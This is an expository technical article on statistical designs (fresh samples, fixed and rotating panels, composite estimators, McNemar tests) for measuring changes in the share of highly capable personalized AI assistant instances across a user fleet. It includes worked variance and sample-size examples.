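# Rotating panels versus fresh samples for tracking capability across personalized AI instances

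## Personalized instances, the exceedance share and the ways to sample again

A personalized AI assistant is a language model that keeps separate notes, past conversations, learned procedures and sometimes weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) for each user or organization. The same product can therefore perform differently on the same task for two people on the same day. Testers have to examine a population of these systems to learn what the product can do, and examine it more than once to learn whether the population is becoming more capable. Since at least the 1940s, survey statisticians have studied how to measure change in populations, mostly of crops, forests and people. They can measure the same units again, draw new ones, or keep part of the old sample and replace the rest. Their choice determines which kinds of change they can detect and how precisely. Choosing is harder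 with AI systems because an assistant with a memory may keep a trace of the test.

### How one model becomes many systems

An *instance* is the AI system as one user or organization uses it. It consists of a *base model*, which all users share and the provider can replace for everyone at once, and whatever that user or organization has added. An organization whose members share one configured deployment is a *tenant*. A product's *fleet* is all of its instances in use at a given time. ChatGPT's fleet has hundreds of millions of instances.

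Most of what users add today is text. In April 2024, ChatGPT got its first *memory store*, the notes and other records that an instance keeps and uses later. According to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*, this was a list of saved notes, and ChatGPT needed a strong cue from the user, such as an explicit request, to add one. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a background process called dreaming, which builds a picture of the user from past conversations. The June 2026 version also updates that picture over time, for example by changing a trip planned for July to a trip taken in July. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also draw on custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. Which sources it uses depends on the user's plan and region, and some users can switch back to the old list of notes. Two accounts can therefore differ in how their memory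 works as well as in what it holds.

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes how Claude, its assistant, saves memory as separate topics during a conversation and, on paid plans, can also search earlier chats. Each project in an account has its own memory space, so one user may have several, and a tester has to decide which one to test against. Memory is on by default for individual plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise plans, where an owner can turn it on. If an owner later turns it off, every member's memories are immediately and permanently deleted, so one administrator can change every instance in a large company between two tests.

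Much of the personal layer of Google's Gemini sits outside the assistant. The Personal Intelligence feature connects Gemini to a user's other Google services, including Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* explains that the feature is off by default and that the user picks the apps. Google's technical paper *Building Personal Intelligence* describes the models as reasoning over these sources in real time. Such an instance could change because new mail has arrived, even if its owner has not used it for weeks.

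Agents, which carry out multi-step work with tools, accumulate procedures as well as facts. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code starts every conversation by loading instruction files written by the user and notes that Claude wrote based on the user's corrections and preferences. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, gives a longer list of what an agent may carry from one session to the next: traces of past episodes, facts, preferences, reusable skills, open tasks, permissions and stored credentials. Permissions and credentials can determine whether an instance finishes a task, even though they add nothing to what it knows.

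Engram, a start-up with $98 million in new funding, changes the model itself. In *Expression of Interest*, a notice on the job board of the investor General Catalyst, Engram describes training models to study a customer's world and form compact memories of it. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* reports that the founders want to put a team's knowledge into the weights, so the unit is a team or a company, and separate weights for each user would be a further step. According to its launch announcement on Venture Capital Access Online, Engram does the studying once, ahead of time. An instance built this way would presumably change at each retraining, whereas a memory store can change with every conversation. Deployment is at an early stage, and AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* lists the company's Microsoft 365 work as still a pilot as of August 2026.

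*Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a description that covers most of these cases. It models a personal agent as five parts: a core model, external tools, user-specific memory, learned skills, and safety or policy constraints. Each part can change without the others. The paper gives the example of an update to an API, the interface through which a program calls an outside service. A light user's agent has no stored skills that depend on the service, so it may recover after one failed call. A power user's agent holds a note on how the old version worked and a report-writing skill built on that note, so the same update may cause problems in several workflows that seem unrelated.

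Qian and colleagues conclude that a tester should hold the event fixed and vary the user's accumulated state, which they call user-conditioned evaluation. Their paper is a position paper, and its two users are constructed profiles. It gives good reason to expect instances of one product to drift apart in capability, with some becoming less capable. It does not measure how far they drift, and the companies' descriptions of their memory features don't include that information either.

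### The exceedance share and what moves it

The *exceedance share* is the proportion of instances in the fleet whose tested capability is above a threshold the tester sets, such as finishing eight out of ten tasks of a certain kind without help. It can reveal when a small group of heavily customized instances becomes far more capable than the rest, even if the fleet's average barely changes.

The exceedance share is useful only if the threshold falls within the fleet's range of capability. If instances hardly differed, the share would be near 0% or 100%, and a new base model could move it from one to the other in a day. The tester could then learn nearly everything from a single test of the base model.

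A *round* is one occasion on which the tester tests a sample of instances. The *net change* is the exceedance share in one round minus the share in the round before. *Repeated sample surveys for monitoring population parameters*, a textbook chapter on survey sampling, gives the general definition for the mean of any quantity. A share is the mean of a variable that takes only the values 0 and 1, so the definition carries over directly. Let $y_{k,t}$ be 1 if instance $k$ is above the threshold in round $t$ and 0 if it is not, and let the fleet have $N$ instances. Then

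$$P_2 - P_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(y_{k,2} - y_{k,1}\right).$$

Each term in the sum is +1 for an instance that has newly crossed the threshold, −1 for one that has fallen back below it, and 0 for all the others. The net change is therefore the share of instances that crossed upwards minus the share that fell back. These two shares are the *gross flows*.

In a hypothetical fleet, the exceedance share rises from 2% to 3% between rounds. For simplicity, no user joins or leaves in that time.

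| | Above in round 2 | Not above in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Above in round 1** | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| **Not above in round 1** | 1.5% | 96.5% | 98.0% |
| **Total** | 3.0% | 97.0% | 100% |

The share of instances above the threshold rose by one percentage point, because 1.5% of all instances newly exceed it and 0.5% fell back below it. In a fleet of a million instances, the number above the threshold rose from 20,000 to 30,000, but only 15,000 were above it both times, so a quarter of the original group has dropped out and half of the current group is new.

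A tester who draws new instances each round learns only the totals, 2% and 3%, and from them the net rise of one point. The share of the fleet that exceeds in both rounds could be anywhere from 0% to 2%, so the share newly above could be between 1% and 3%, and the share fallen back between 0% and 2%. Every capable instance may have stayed capable while some others joined them, or all of them may have lapsed and been replaced by a larger group. Only a tester who retests the same instances can distinguish these cases.

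If the same instances stay above the threshold round after round, someone can examine each one, find the skills or tenant settings they share, and apply safeguards to those instances. If the group keeps changing, any list of its members will be out of date by the next round, so a safeguard has to cover the whole fleet.

For a single user's agent, Qian and colleagues propose a similar measure, the fraction of tasks solved before an event that the agent fails afterwards. This also requires testing the same user's state before and after the event. The corresponding figure for the invented fleet is the 25% of capable instances that lost the capability.

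Gross flows are also easier to get wrong than the net change. A language model's performance varies from run to run, so an unchanged instance near the threshold may pass one round and fail the next. Suppose that 2% of the fleet is truly above the threshold and no instance changes between rounds. Suppose also that the test wrongly passes 0.5% of the instances below the threshold and wrongly fails 10% of those above it, independently in each round. The tester would then record about 0.67% of the fleet as newly above and another 0.67% as fallen back. These errors cancel in the net change, which is correctly zero, but the false fallbacks alone would outnumber the real ones in the table. Anyone who reports gross flows therefore needs to know the test's error rates, and the simplest way to estimate them is to run the test several times on the same instance within a round.

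### Fresh samples, fixed panels and rotating panels

How much a tester can learn about flows depends on the *overlap*, the fraction of one round's sample that the tester also tested in the round before. A *fresh sample* has no overlap, because each round the tester draws a new random sample from the current fleet, independently of the earlier ones. In a *fixed panel*, the tester tests the same sample every round. In a *rotating panel*, the tester replaces a set fraction of the sample each round, and each instance stays for a limited number of rounds.

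In the diagram below each letter stands for a different group of 500 instances, and every round tests 1,000.

| Design | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Overlap | Different instances tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample | A B | C D | E F | G H | 0% | 4,000 |
| Fixed panel | A B | A B | A B | A B | 100% | 1,000 |
| Rotating panel | A B | B C | C D | D E | 50% | 2,500 |

All three come from survey sampling, and the textbook chapter treats them as ways to monitor quantities such as the carbon in a country's soil. It traces the use of earlier samples to make a current estimate more precise back to papers by Jessen in 1942 and Patterson in 1950, and the general theory to Gurney and Daly in 1965. The chapter also describes other compromises. A supplemented panel keeps the same core of units in every round and adds new units each time. A serially alternating design uses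 each sample every other round, so rounds 1 and 3 share their units, as do rounds 2 and 4.

In the invented fleet, a fixed panel of 1,000 would contain on average 15 instances that newly exceed the threshold in round 2 and 5 that have fallen back below it. The rotating panel has two results only for the 500 instances of group B, so the tester can expect seven or eight new crossings and two or three fallbacks. Fresh samples would contain about 20 instances above the threshold in the first round and 30 in the second, but the tester could not link results between rounds. All these counts are small enough to vary a good deal by chance alone.

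Rotation also limits how long a history the tester can see. If an instance in group B crosses the threshold in round 2, it leaves the panel before round 3, so the tester cannot tell whether it stayed above. The chapter mentions an "in-for-three" scheme, in which units remain for three consecutive surveys. This would follow the instance for one more round but would bring in new ones more slowly. A fixed panel gives the longest histories, but it is drawn from the fleet as it was in round 1, so it includes nobody who started using the product later.

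Users cancel their subscriptions, and an AI instance may store what happened in a test. Neither problem arises with soil sampling locations, so the soil survey results need some adjustment before they apply to a fleet of assistants.

As far as public documents show, no AI provider or testing institute applies any of these designs to user instances. OpenAI's published memory evaluations compare the 2024, 2025 and 2026 generations of its memory system on how well ChatGPT carries context forward, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. OpenAI does not describe retesting particular users' instances to see how they have changed.

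The research literature has a similar gap. Qian and colleagues checked 15 public benchmark protocols and found none that met all four of their conditions: an explicit change at some point in time, state that persists across the change, a measured effect on another part of the agent, and variation in the user's state. Their audit covered published benchmarks, so it cannot rule out that a provider privately follows a panel of its users' instances. A benchmark could also meet all four conditions using only profiles that researchers made up, and an exceedance share cannot be estimated from such profiles, however realistic they are. Estimating one requires drawing instances at random from a real fleet, and for most products only the provider has the list to draw from.

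## How precisely each design measures a change in the share

Suppose a provider draws 2,000 instances at random from the invented fleet in each round, and its test classifies every one of them correctly. The measured change will still differ from the true rise of one percentage point, because each sample will, by chance, contain a slightly higher or lower share of capable instances than the fleet does. The *standard error* is the typical size of this error. Its square, the *variance*, is easier to calculate with. The fleet figures in this section are worked examples, which assume that the fleet is much larger than the sample and that no instances join or leave.

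### The variance with fresh samples and with a fixed panel

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the exceedance shares in the two rounds, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the remaining shares, $1-p_1$ and $1-p_2$. A single instance's score of 0 or 1 has a variance of $pq$, and averaging over $n$ instances divides the variance by $n$. Two fresh samples have nothing to do with each other, so their variances add:

$$V_{\text{fresh}} = \frac{p_1q_1 + p_2q_2}{n}.$$

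With shares of 2% and 3% and 2,000 instances a round, the standard error of the change is 0.49 percentage points. In counts, the tester can expect 40 capable instances in the first round and 60 in the second, a rise of 20 with a standard error of about 10.

In a fixed panel the tester can subtract each instance's first score from its second. Let $b$ and $c$ be the gross flows, upwards and downwards. The mean difference is then the net change, $b-c$. The squared difference is 1 for every instance that changed sides and 0 for the rest, so its mean is $b+c$. A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, which gives

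$$V_{\text{panel}} = \frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}.$$

In the invented fleet, $b$ is 1.5% and $c$ is 0.5%, so the standard error is 0.32 points. On average, 1,930 of the 2,000 instances are below the threshold both times and 30 are above it both times, and none of these affect the measured change. With fresh samples, such instances can affect it, because if the second sample happens to include more of the steadily capable instances than the first, the tester measures a rise that did not happen.

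The two formulas differ by twice a covariance. Let $a$ be the share of instances above the threshold in both rounds, so that $p_1 = a + c$ and $p_2 = a + b$. Putting these into the formulas and subtracting gives

$$(p_1q_1 + p_2q_2) - \left(b + c - (b-c)^2\right) = 2\,(a - p_1p_2).$$

The term in the last bracket is the covariance of the two scores. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) defines the covariance of two yes-or-no events as the probability that both happen minus what that probability would be if they were independent. Here it is 1.5% minus 0.06%, or 0.0144. Wood's *On the Covariance Between Related Horvitz-Thompson Estimators* starts from the same rule for repeated surveys in general, which is that the variance of a change is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance.

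Dividing the covariance by $\sqrt{p_1q_1p_2q_2}$ turns it into a correlation, which is 0.60 in this fleet. According to Cantwell's *Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys*, if both rounds have the same variance, full overlap multiplies the variance of the change by one minus the correlation. That would leave 40% of the fresh samples' variance. The exact figure is 41% because the variances in the two rounds differ slightly. A rotating panel's variance falls between those of full overlap and fresh samples.

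When shares are small, the squared terms are negligible, so the ratio of the panel's variance to that of fresh samples is about $(b+c)/(p_1+p_2)$. In the example with 2,000 instances, 40 switched between pass and fail, and the tester counted 100 passes over both rounds, so the ratio is about 0.4.

Researchers comparing language models already use the same kind of cancellation, with questions in place of instances. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference between two models question by question instead of comparing their averages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Wang's 2025 finding that pairing can make a comparison several times more powerful, and Messing's 2026 finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Pairing by question removes the chance variation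 from drawing easy or hard questions. A tester can also do this with fresh samples by setting the same questions in both rounds, but only a panel also removes the chance variation from drawing more or less capable instances.

### How many instances a tester needs

Testers usually plan a sample so that it has 80% power at the 5% level. This means that they will report a change in only 5% of cases when there is none, and will detect a real change of the planned size in 80% of cases. If $v$ is the variance for a single instance (the numerator in either formula above) and $d$ is the change to detect, the number of instances needed in each round is approximately

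$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, v}{d^2}.$$

To detect a rise from 2% to 3%, a tester needs about 3,820 instances a round with fresh samples and about 1,560 with a fixed panel. With 2,000 instances a round, the tester would detect the rise 53% of the time with fresh samples and 89% of the time with the panel.

A one-point change is small by the standards of AI testing. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, warns that even a two-point gap in accuracy on a benchmark of a few thousand items is often within the noise. In its re-analysis of a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The exceedance share can be measured more precisely than an accuracy near 50%, because $pq$ is much smaller when $p$ is close to zero, but the changes that matter are usually smaller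 too.

The panel's sample size depends on the gross flows, which the tester doesn't know before the second round. Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare two diagnostic tests on the same patients. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for the share of discordant results, which is at least the net difference and at most the share expected if the two results were independent. In the invented fleet, between 1% and 4.9% of instances could change sides, so a panel could need between 780 and 3,820 instances a round. A cautious tester can plan for the upper end and reduce the panel after seeing the first flows.

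### An exact test on the instances that changed

After two rounds with a panel of 2,000, the tester might find that 30 instances are newly above the threshold and 10 have fallen back. *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947) provides the standard test of whether the fleet's share has risen. The test excludes the 1,960 instances that stayed on the same side. If the fleet's share has not changed, upward and downward crossings are equally likely, so each of the 40 changes is like a fair coin toss. The exact version of the test gives the probability that 40 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10, in either direction. That probability is 0.0022, which is strong evidence of a rise.

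Two fresh samples with the same totals, 40 capable instances out of 2,000 and then 60 out of 2,000, give a p-value of about 0.043, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

McNemar's test also has a quicker version, which divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum and treats the result as normally distributed. For 30 and 10 this gives 0.0016, close enough to the exact answer. The approximation is less reliable when few instances change, which can happen even in a large panel if the exceedance share is small. If four instances are newly above the threshold and none has fallen back, it gives 0.046, which is significant at the 5% level. But the exact probability is 0.125, because four coin tosses all come out the same one time in eight. Even if all the changes are in the same direction, the exact test needs at least six to reach the 5% level. *The aggregation paradox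 for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* cites a textbook rule of thumb that the exact version should be used when fewer than about 20 pairs have changed.

The exact test never raises false alarms more often than its stated rate, but this makes it less sensitive. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false-alarm rates of five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The normal approximation exceeded the nominal 5% rate in 29% of the scenarios, but its highest rate was 5.37%. The exact test's rate averaged 2%. They recommend against using the exact test and prefer the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. The mid-p version doesn't guarantee the 5% limit, but it never exceeded it in these scenarios.

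The example with four changes doesn't contradict these results. Fagerland and colleagues averaged over every number of changes that could have occurred. With one, two or three changes, the normal approximation never gives a significant result, and the low false-positive rate in those cases offsets the high rate at four. For a tester who already knows that exactly four instances changed, the exact probability or the mid-p value of 0.063 is more useful.

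The choice of test version can change the conclusion at the 5% level even with more data. Fagerland and colleagues re-analysed a published study of 161 patients with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, who received further treatment after a transplant. Sixteen gained a complete response and six lost one. The p-value is 0.033 with the normal approximation, 0.035 with the mid-p version and 0.053 with the exact test.

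All three versions of the test agree for the invented fleet. A tester who wants the exact test's guarantee should plan for somewhat more than 1,560 instances. In one set of comparisons by Fagerland and colleagues, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average, while the normal approximation needed 42 and the mid-p version 43. According to *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, the free program G*Power calculates the exact test's power from an odds ratio and the share of instances that change. In this fleet, the odds ratio is three new exceeders for each fallback, and the share that changes is 2%.

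### What sets the correlation

The panel's advantage depends on how many capable instances stay capable. In the invented fleet, 75% of them do. The table varies that percentage and keeps the shares at 2% and 3%.

| Capable in round 1 and still capable in round 2 | Correlation | Standard error with 2,000 instances | Instances per round for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 0.49 points | 3,820 |
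| 25% | 0.18 | 0.45 points | 3,130 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.39 points | 2,350 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.32 points | 1,560 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.26 points | 1,090 |
| 100% | 0.81 | 0.22 points | 780 |

In the top row, an instance that was capable in round 1 is no more likely than any other to be capable in round 2. Retesting it gives no more information about the net change than testing a new instance, so the panel is no more precise than fresh samples.

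The bottom row shows that the correlation can't reach 1 when the share rises. At most, every instance above the threshold in round 1 is still there in round 2, so $a$ can't exceed $p_1$ and the covariance can't exceed $p_1 - p_1p_2$, or $p_1q_2$. Dividing by $\sqrt{p_1q_1p_2q_2}$ gives the ceiling on the correlation:

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1q_2}{p_2q_1}}.$$

In the invented fleet, the ceiling on the correlation is 0.81, which is reached only when no instance falls back. The ceiling drops as the change gets larger. It would be 0.70 if the share doubled from 2% to 4%, and 0.48 if the share rose from 2% to 8%. A panel therefore helps least when the share is rising fast, but the tester also needs it less then, because a large change is easy to see.

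Persistence can therefore be strong even when the correlation is modest. Pohle and colleagues give an example from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892 and 1893. Two of 199 vaccinated patients died, against 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients, yet the correlation between vaccination and recovery was only 0.23. The highest correlation possible with those totals was about 0.28. They recommend measures that account for this maximum, such as Cole's coefficient, which for positive dependence is the covariance divided by its largest possible value. The coefficient is 0.83 for the smallpox data and 0.74 for the invented fleet. Cole's coefficient better measures how persistent capability is, but the panel's precision depends on the ordinary correlation.

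No AI provider appears to have published a correlation of this kind for its users' instances, but surveys of people give an idea of the range. Cantwell, writing at the US Census Bureau, considers a month-to-month correlation of 0.8 realistic for employment, about 0.5 for unemployment, and 0.2 or even 0 for some other characteristics. Unemployment is probably the closer comparison, because it affects only a minority of people at any time and people move in and out of it.

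The time between rounds also matters. Andersson, Andersson and Lundquist, in *Estimation of change in a rotation panel design*, used data from the Swedish labour force survey. Over a quarter, with seven-eighths of the sample kept, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.73 for the number of people employed and 0.47 for the number unemployed. Over a year, with half the sample kept, it was 0.30 and 0.14. Part of the drop comes from the smaller overlap. Dividing by the overlap still leaves a drop from roughly 0.83 to 0.60 for employment and from 0.54 to 0.28 for unemployment, so people's situations also became less predictable from their earlier ones. An instance whose memory changes with every conversation could become less predictable faster than a person's employment does, or it could stay predictable for a long time if it saves a useful skill and keeps using it.

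A tester can estimate the correlation from the first two rounds, but Andersson and colleagues warn that the estimate will probably be too high, because people who answer both times tend to have more stable lives than people who drop out. When the correlation is high, even a small error in it has a large effect on the estimated variance of the change. If the true correlation is 0.80 and the tester estimates 0.85, the estimated variance is a quarter too low, and the tester will be too confident about the change.

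Records the provider already holds can narrow the gap between the designs. The Swedish statisticians adjusted their estimates using each person's age and whether that person was on the register of job seekers. In the comparison between consecutive quarters, this reduced the variance of the estimated number employed by about 22%, but the variance of the change by only 11%. In the comparison across a year, with less overlap and a lower correlation, the reductions were 25% and 20%. The adjustment removes stable differences between people, and a large overlap already cancels many of these. A provider that adjusted for subscription plan, account age and amount of use would presumably gain more precision with fresh samples than with a panel.

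### How a noisy test weakens the panel

All the figures so far assume a perfect test. Suppose instead that it misses 10% of the instances above the threshold and wrongly passes 1% of those below it, and that errors in one round are independent of errors in the other. The measured share is then $0.01 + 0.89p$, so the tester records 2.78% in round 1 and 3.67% in round 2, a rise of 0.89 points instead of 1.

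False passes raise the variance in each round, for the panel and fresh samples alike. The test's errors also multiply the covariance between an instance's two scores by $0.89^2$, reducing it from 0.0144 to 0.0114. Together these effects reduce the correlation from 0.60 to 0.37, and the panel's variance rises from 41% to 63% of the fresh samples' variance. To detect the same change in the fleet with 80% power, the panel now needs about 3,920 instances a round instead of 1,560, and fresh samples need about 6,180 instead of 3,820. The panel is still more precise, but with this test it needs slightly more instances than fresh samples would need with an error-free test.

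The apparent gross flows grow as well. The next table traces them to their sources, in percentages of the whole fleet.

| True history | Share of fleet | Recorded as newly above | Recorded as fallen back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below in both rounds | 96.5% | 0.96% | 0.96% |
| Above in both rounds | 1.5% | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| Newly above | 1.5% | 1.34% | less than 0.01% |
| Fallen back | 0.5% | less than 0.01% | 0.45% |
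| **Total (before rounding)** | **100%** | **2.43%** | **1.54%** |

The tester would report that 2.4% of the fleet is newly above the threshold and 1.5% has fallen back below it, when the true figures are 1.5% and 0.5%. About seven in ten of the reported fallbacks would be false. Most of the error comes from the 1% rate of false passes, because it applies to nearly the whole fleet. In a panel of 2,000, the tester would find about 49 new exceeders and 31 fallbacks, and McNemar's exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.06. With a perfect test, the same change gave a p-value of 0.0022.

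Because so few instances pass, the tester can remove most false passes with little extra testing, by retesting each instance that passes and counting it as capable only if it passes again. In the example, this adds about 56 tests in the first round and 73 in the second. If the errors in the two runs are independent, the rate of false passes falls from 1% to 0.01%, while the rate of misses rises from 10% to 19%. The panel then needs about 2,510 instances a round instead of 3,920. If instances learn from being tested, however, the second run may not measure the same state as the first.

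Labour statisticians have studied false flows for decades. *Reporting Errors and Labor Market Dynamics* (Poterba and Summers, 1986) examined the US Current Population Survey, which interviews many of the same people in consecutive months. Correcting for misclassification cut the estimated number of monthly moves between employment, unemployment and being outside the labour force from 12.6 million to 5.2 million. The correction changed the totals far less, raising the number of unemployed people from 7.27 million to 7.53 million.

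The error rates came from repeat interviews, held about a week after the first and covering the same period. When the second interviewer could not see the original answers, more than 5% of people received a different classification. Disagreements were much rarer in a group whose second interviewers could see the answers, perhaps because some copied them to save work. An AI tester who estimates error rates by running a test twice should therefore hide the first result from the human or model grading the second run.

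If the error rates are known and there are only two states, above and below the threshold, the correction takes a few steps. For the invented fleet, the tester subtracts 0.01 from each measured share and divides by 0.89, which recovers the true shares of 2% and 3%. Dividing the measured covariance by $0.89^2$ recovers the true covariance of 0.0144. Adding the product of the two corrected shares gives the 1.5% of instances above the threshold in both rounds, and subtracting that 1.5% from each corrected share gives the true flows. Poterba and Summers made the equivalent correction for three states, using a matrix of error rates.

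The correction can also produce impossible results. For men aged 25 to 59, Poterba and Summers obtained negative numbers of people entering and leaving the labour force. They suggested that some errors might persist from month to month, contrary to their main assumption. When they assumed that half the people made all the errors, at twice the average rate, the corrections to the flows shrank by at most 16%. In a more extreme case, with one group making errors at five times the average rate, the corrections shrank by 28% on average.

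Persistent errors are plausible for AI instances too. If a user's custom instructions make an assistant answer in a format that the grader can't read, the assistant will fail in every round. This biases the exceedance share but creates no false flows and doesn't weaken the panel. A correction that treats all errors as independent would then remove real flows along with the false ones.

Neither design protects against error rates that change between rounds. If an update to the grader raised the rate of false passes from 1% to 1.5%, the measured share in round 2 would rise by almost half a percentage point, about half as much as the real change. A tester can check for this by keeping the first round's transcripts and regrading them with the new grader.

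## How many instances to keep from round to round

Full overlap measures net change most precisely, but testers usually want other figures from the same sample, such as the exceedance share today or its average over a year. William Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques* recommends keeping the same sample in every round to measure change, drawing a new sample each round to measure an average over several rounds, and replacing part of the sample each round to measure the current level.

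The best overlap depends on the purpose. Nijman, Verbeek and van Soest (1991), in *The efficiency of rotating-panel designs in an analysis-of-variance model*, compared panels whose members stay for one to twelve rounds. With equal numbers in every round, they found long stays best for estimating the difference between two rounds and fresh samples best for estimating a twelve-round average.

### Averages and current levels

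In the invented fleet, the average share over the two rounds is 2.5%. With 2,000 instances a round, its standard error is 0.25 percentage points with fresh samples and 0.31 with a fixed panel. The panel does worse because the variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance between rounds, whereas the variance of a difference subtracts that covariance term. If a panel happens to contain too many capable instances, its share is too high in both rounds. Averaging the rounds leaves that error in, while subtracting one from the other removes most of it. To match the fresh samples, the panel would need about 3,180 instances a round.

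A fixed panel and fresh samples give equally precise estimates of the share above the threshold in round 2. Both have a standard error of 0.38 points, because both test 2,000 instances in that round. A partly renewed sample can be slightly more precise. Suppose the tester keeps 1,000 instances from round 1 and adds 1,000 new ones, and the round 1 share was 2.4% among the kept instances but 2.0% in the whole sample. The kept instances were then probably a little more capable than the fleet, and since capability persists, their share in round 2 is probably too high as well. The tester can adjust it downwards. This adjustment is possible only with partial overlap, because it requires both retested instances and a larger round 1 sample to compare them with.

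Jessen used earlier samples in this way in a 1942 bulletin on farm surveys, and Patterson (1950), in *Sampling on Successive Occasions with Partial Replacement of Units*, extended the theory to longer series of rounds. For two rounds, let $u$ be the fraction of the sample that the tester replaces and $\rho$ the correlation between an instance's two scores. With the best weights, the variance of the current share, relative to that of a simple average of the same size, is

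$$\frac{1-u\rho^2}{1-u^2\rho^2}.$$

The best fraction to replace is $1/(1+\sqrt{1-\rho^2})$. At the invented fleet's correlation of $\rho = 0.6$, the tester keeps 44% of the sample and reduces the variance by 10%. At a correlation of 0.8, the tester keeps only 37.5% and reduces it by 20%. A smaller retested group is enough when capability is more persistent, because each retest gives more information about how that group differs from the fleet. The gain is modest in either case. In the invented fleet, keeping half the sample lowers the standard error of the current share from 0.38 to 0.36 points.

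### Combining retested and new instances

The precision of the estimated net change depends much more on the overlap. Cantwell gives an example in which each round consists of two groups of equal size and the correlation is 0.8. If the variance of the change is 1 with no overlap, it is 0.6 when one group stays and 0.2 when both do. These figures come from subtracting one round's simple average from the next. With half overlap, that calculation gives the retested group and the new group equal weight, although the retested group provides a far more precise measure of change.

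A *composite estimator* makes better use of the retested group by combining the current round's results with earlier ones. In the diagram of the rotating panel, round 2 tests groups B and C and round 3 tests groups C and D. Let $x_{3,C}$ be the share of group C above the threshold in round 3, and so on. The tester can estimate the fleet's share in round 3 by averaging the two current groups:

$$\tfrac12\,(x_{3,C}+x_{3,D}).$$

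Or the tester can take the average from round 2 and add the change in group C:

$$\tfrac12\,(x_{2,B}+x_{2,C}) + (x_{3,C}-x_{2,C}).$$

Both are correct on average. The composite estimator gives the current average a weight of $1-k$ and the updated old average a weight of $k$. Collecting the terms gives

$$\tfrac12(1-k)\,x_{3,D}+\tfrac12(1+k)\,x_{3,C}-\tfrac12k\,x_{2,C}+\tfrac12k\,x_{2,B}.$$

The weights on round 3 add up to 1 and the weights on round 2 add up to 0, so the round 2 results correct for luck in the draw without pulling the estimate towards the old share. If group C happens to contain too many capable instances, its shares in both rounds tend to be too high, and the errors partly cancel because the two shares have weights of opposite sign.

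In Cantwell's example, the simple average has a variance of 0.5. The variance falls to 0.444 with $k=0.2$ and to 0.433 with the best $k$, one third. With $k=0.2$, the composite estimate is worse than the simple average if the correlation is below one third. The correlation was only 0.37 with the noisy test discussed earlier, so compositing gains almost nothing there.

Cantwell then lets the weights on the two rounds vary separately. The next table compares the resulting estimators at a correlation of 0.8.

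| Overlap | Estimator | Variance of the change | Variance of the current share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Simple averages | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Half | Simple averages | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Half | Composite, best weights for the current share | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Half | Composite, best weights for the change | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Half | No earlier rounds, 5/6 of the weight on the retested group | 0.33 | 0.72 |
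| Full | Simple averages | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Within the composite family, the choice of weights hardly matters. Tuning them for change raises the variance of the current share only from 0.405 to 0.412. The choice matters more when the tester uses only the two rounds and weights the groups purely for change. The best estimate of the change then gives the retested group 5/6 of the weight, because most of that group's sampling error cancels when the tester subtracts its first share from its second. An estimate of the current share has no such cancellation, so using the same weights makes it depend mostly on one group. Its variance rises from 0.50 to 0.72, as if the tester had discarded three tenths of the sample.

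The tester could use equal weights for the share and unequal weights for the change, but the published change would then not match the difference between the published shares. Suppose the retested group of 1,000 in the invented fleet goes from 24 capable instances to 32, the departing group had 16, and the new group has 28. The simple shares are 2.0% and 3.0%, a rise of 1 point, but the weighted estimate of the rise is 0.92 points. Cantwell notes that government statistical releases usually require the figures to agree. A tester who publishes a regular series of shares should probably use a composite estimator for the same reason. For an internal alarm that only has to detect a rise, the weighted difference is simpler and more precise.

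With half overlap and 2,000 instances a round, the simple difference has a standard error of 0.41 points in the invented fleet. The tester can get a smaller error by estimating the change separately in the 1,000 retested instances (standard error 0.45 points) and between the departing and new groups (0.70), then averaging the two estimates. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives the retested instances 71% of the weight and lowers the standard error to 0.38. To detect the rise with 80% power, the tester would need about 2,690 instances a round with the simple difference and 2,220 with the weighted average.

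The table below shows what different overlaps would achieve in this fleet. All entries are standard errors in percentage points.

| Overlap | Change, simple difference | Change, weighted by precision | Simple average of both rounds | Round 2 share, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

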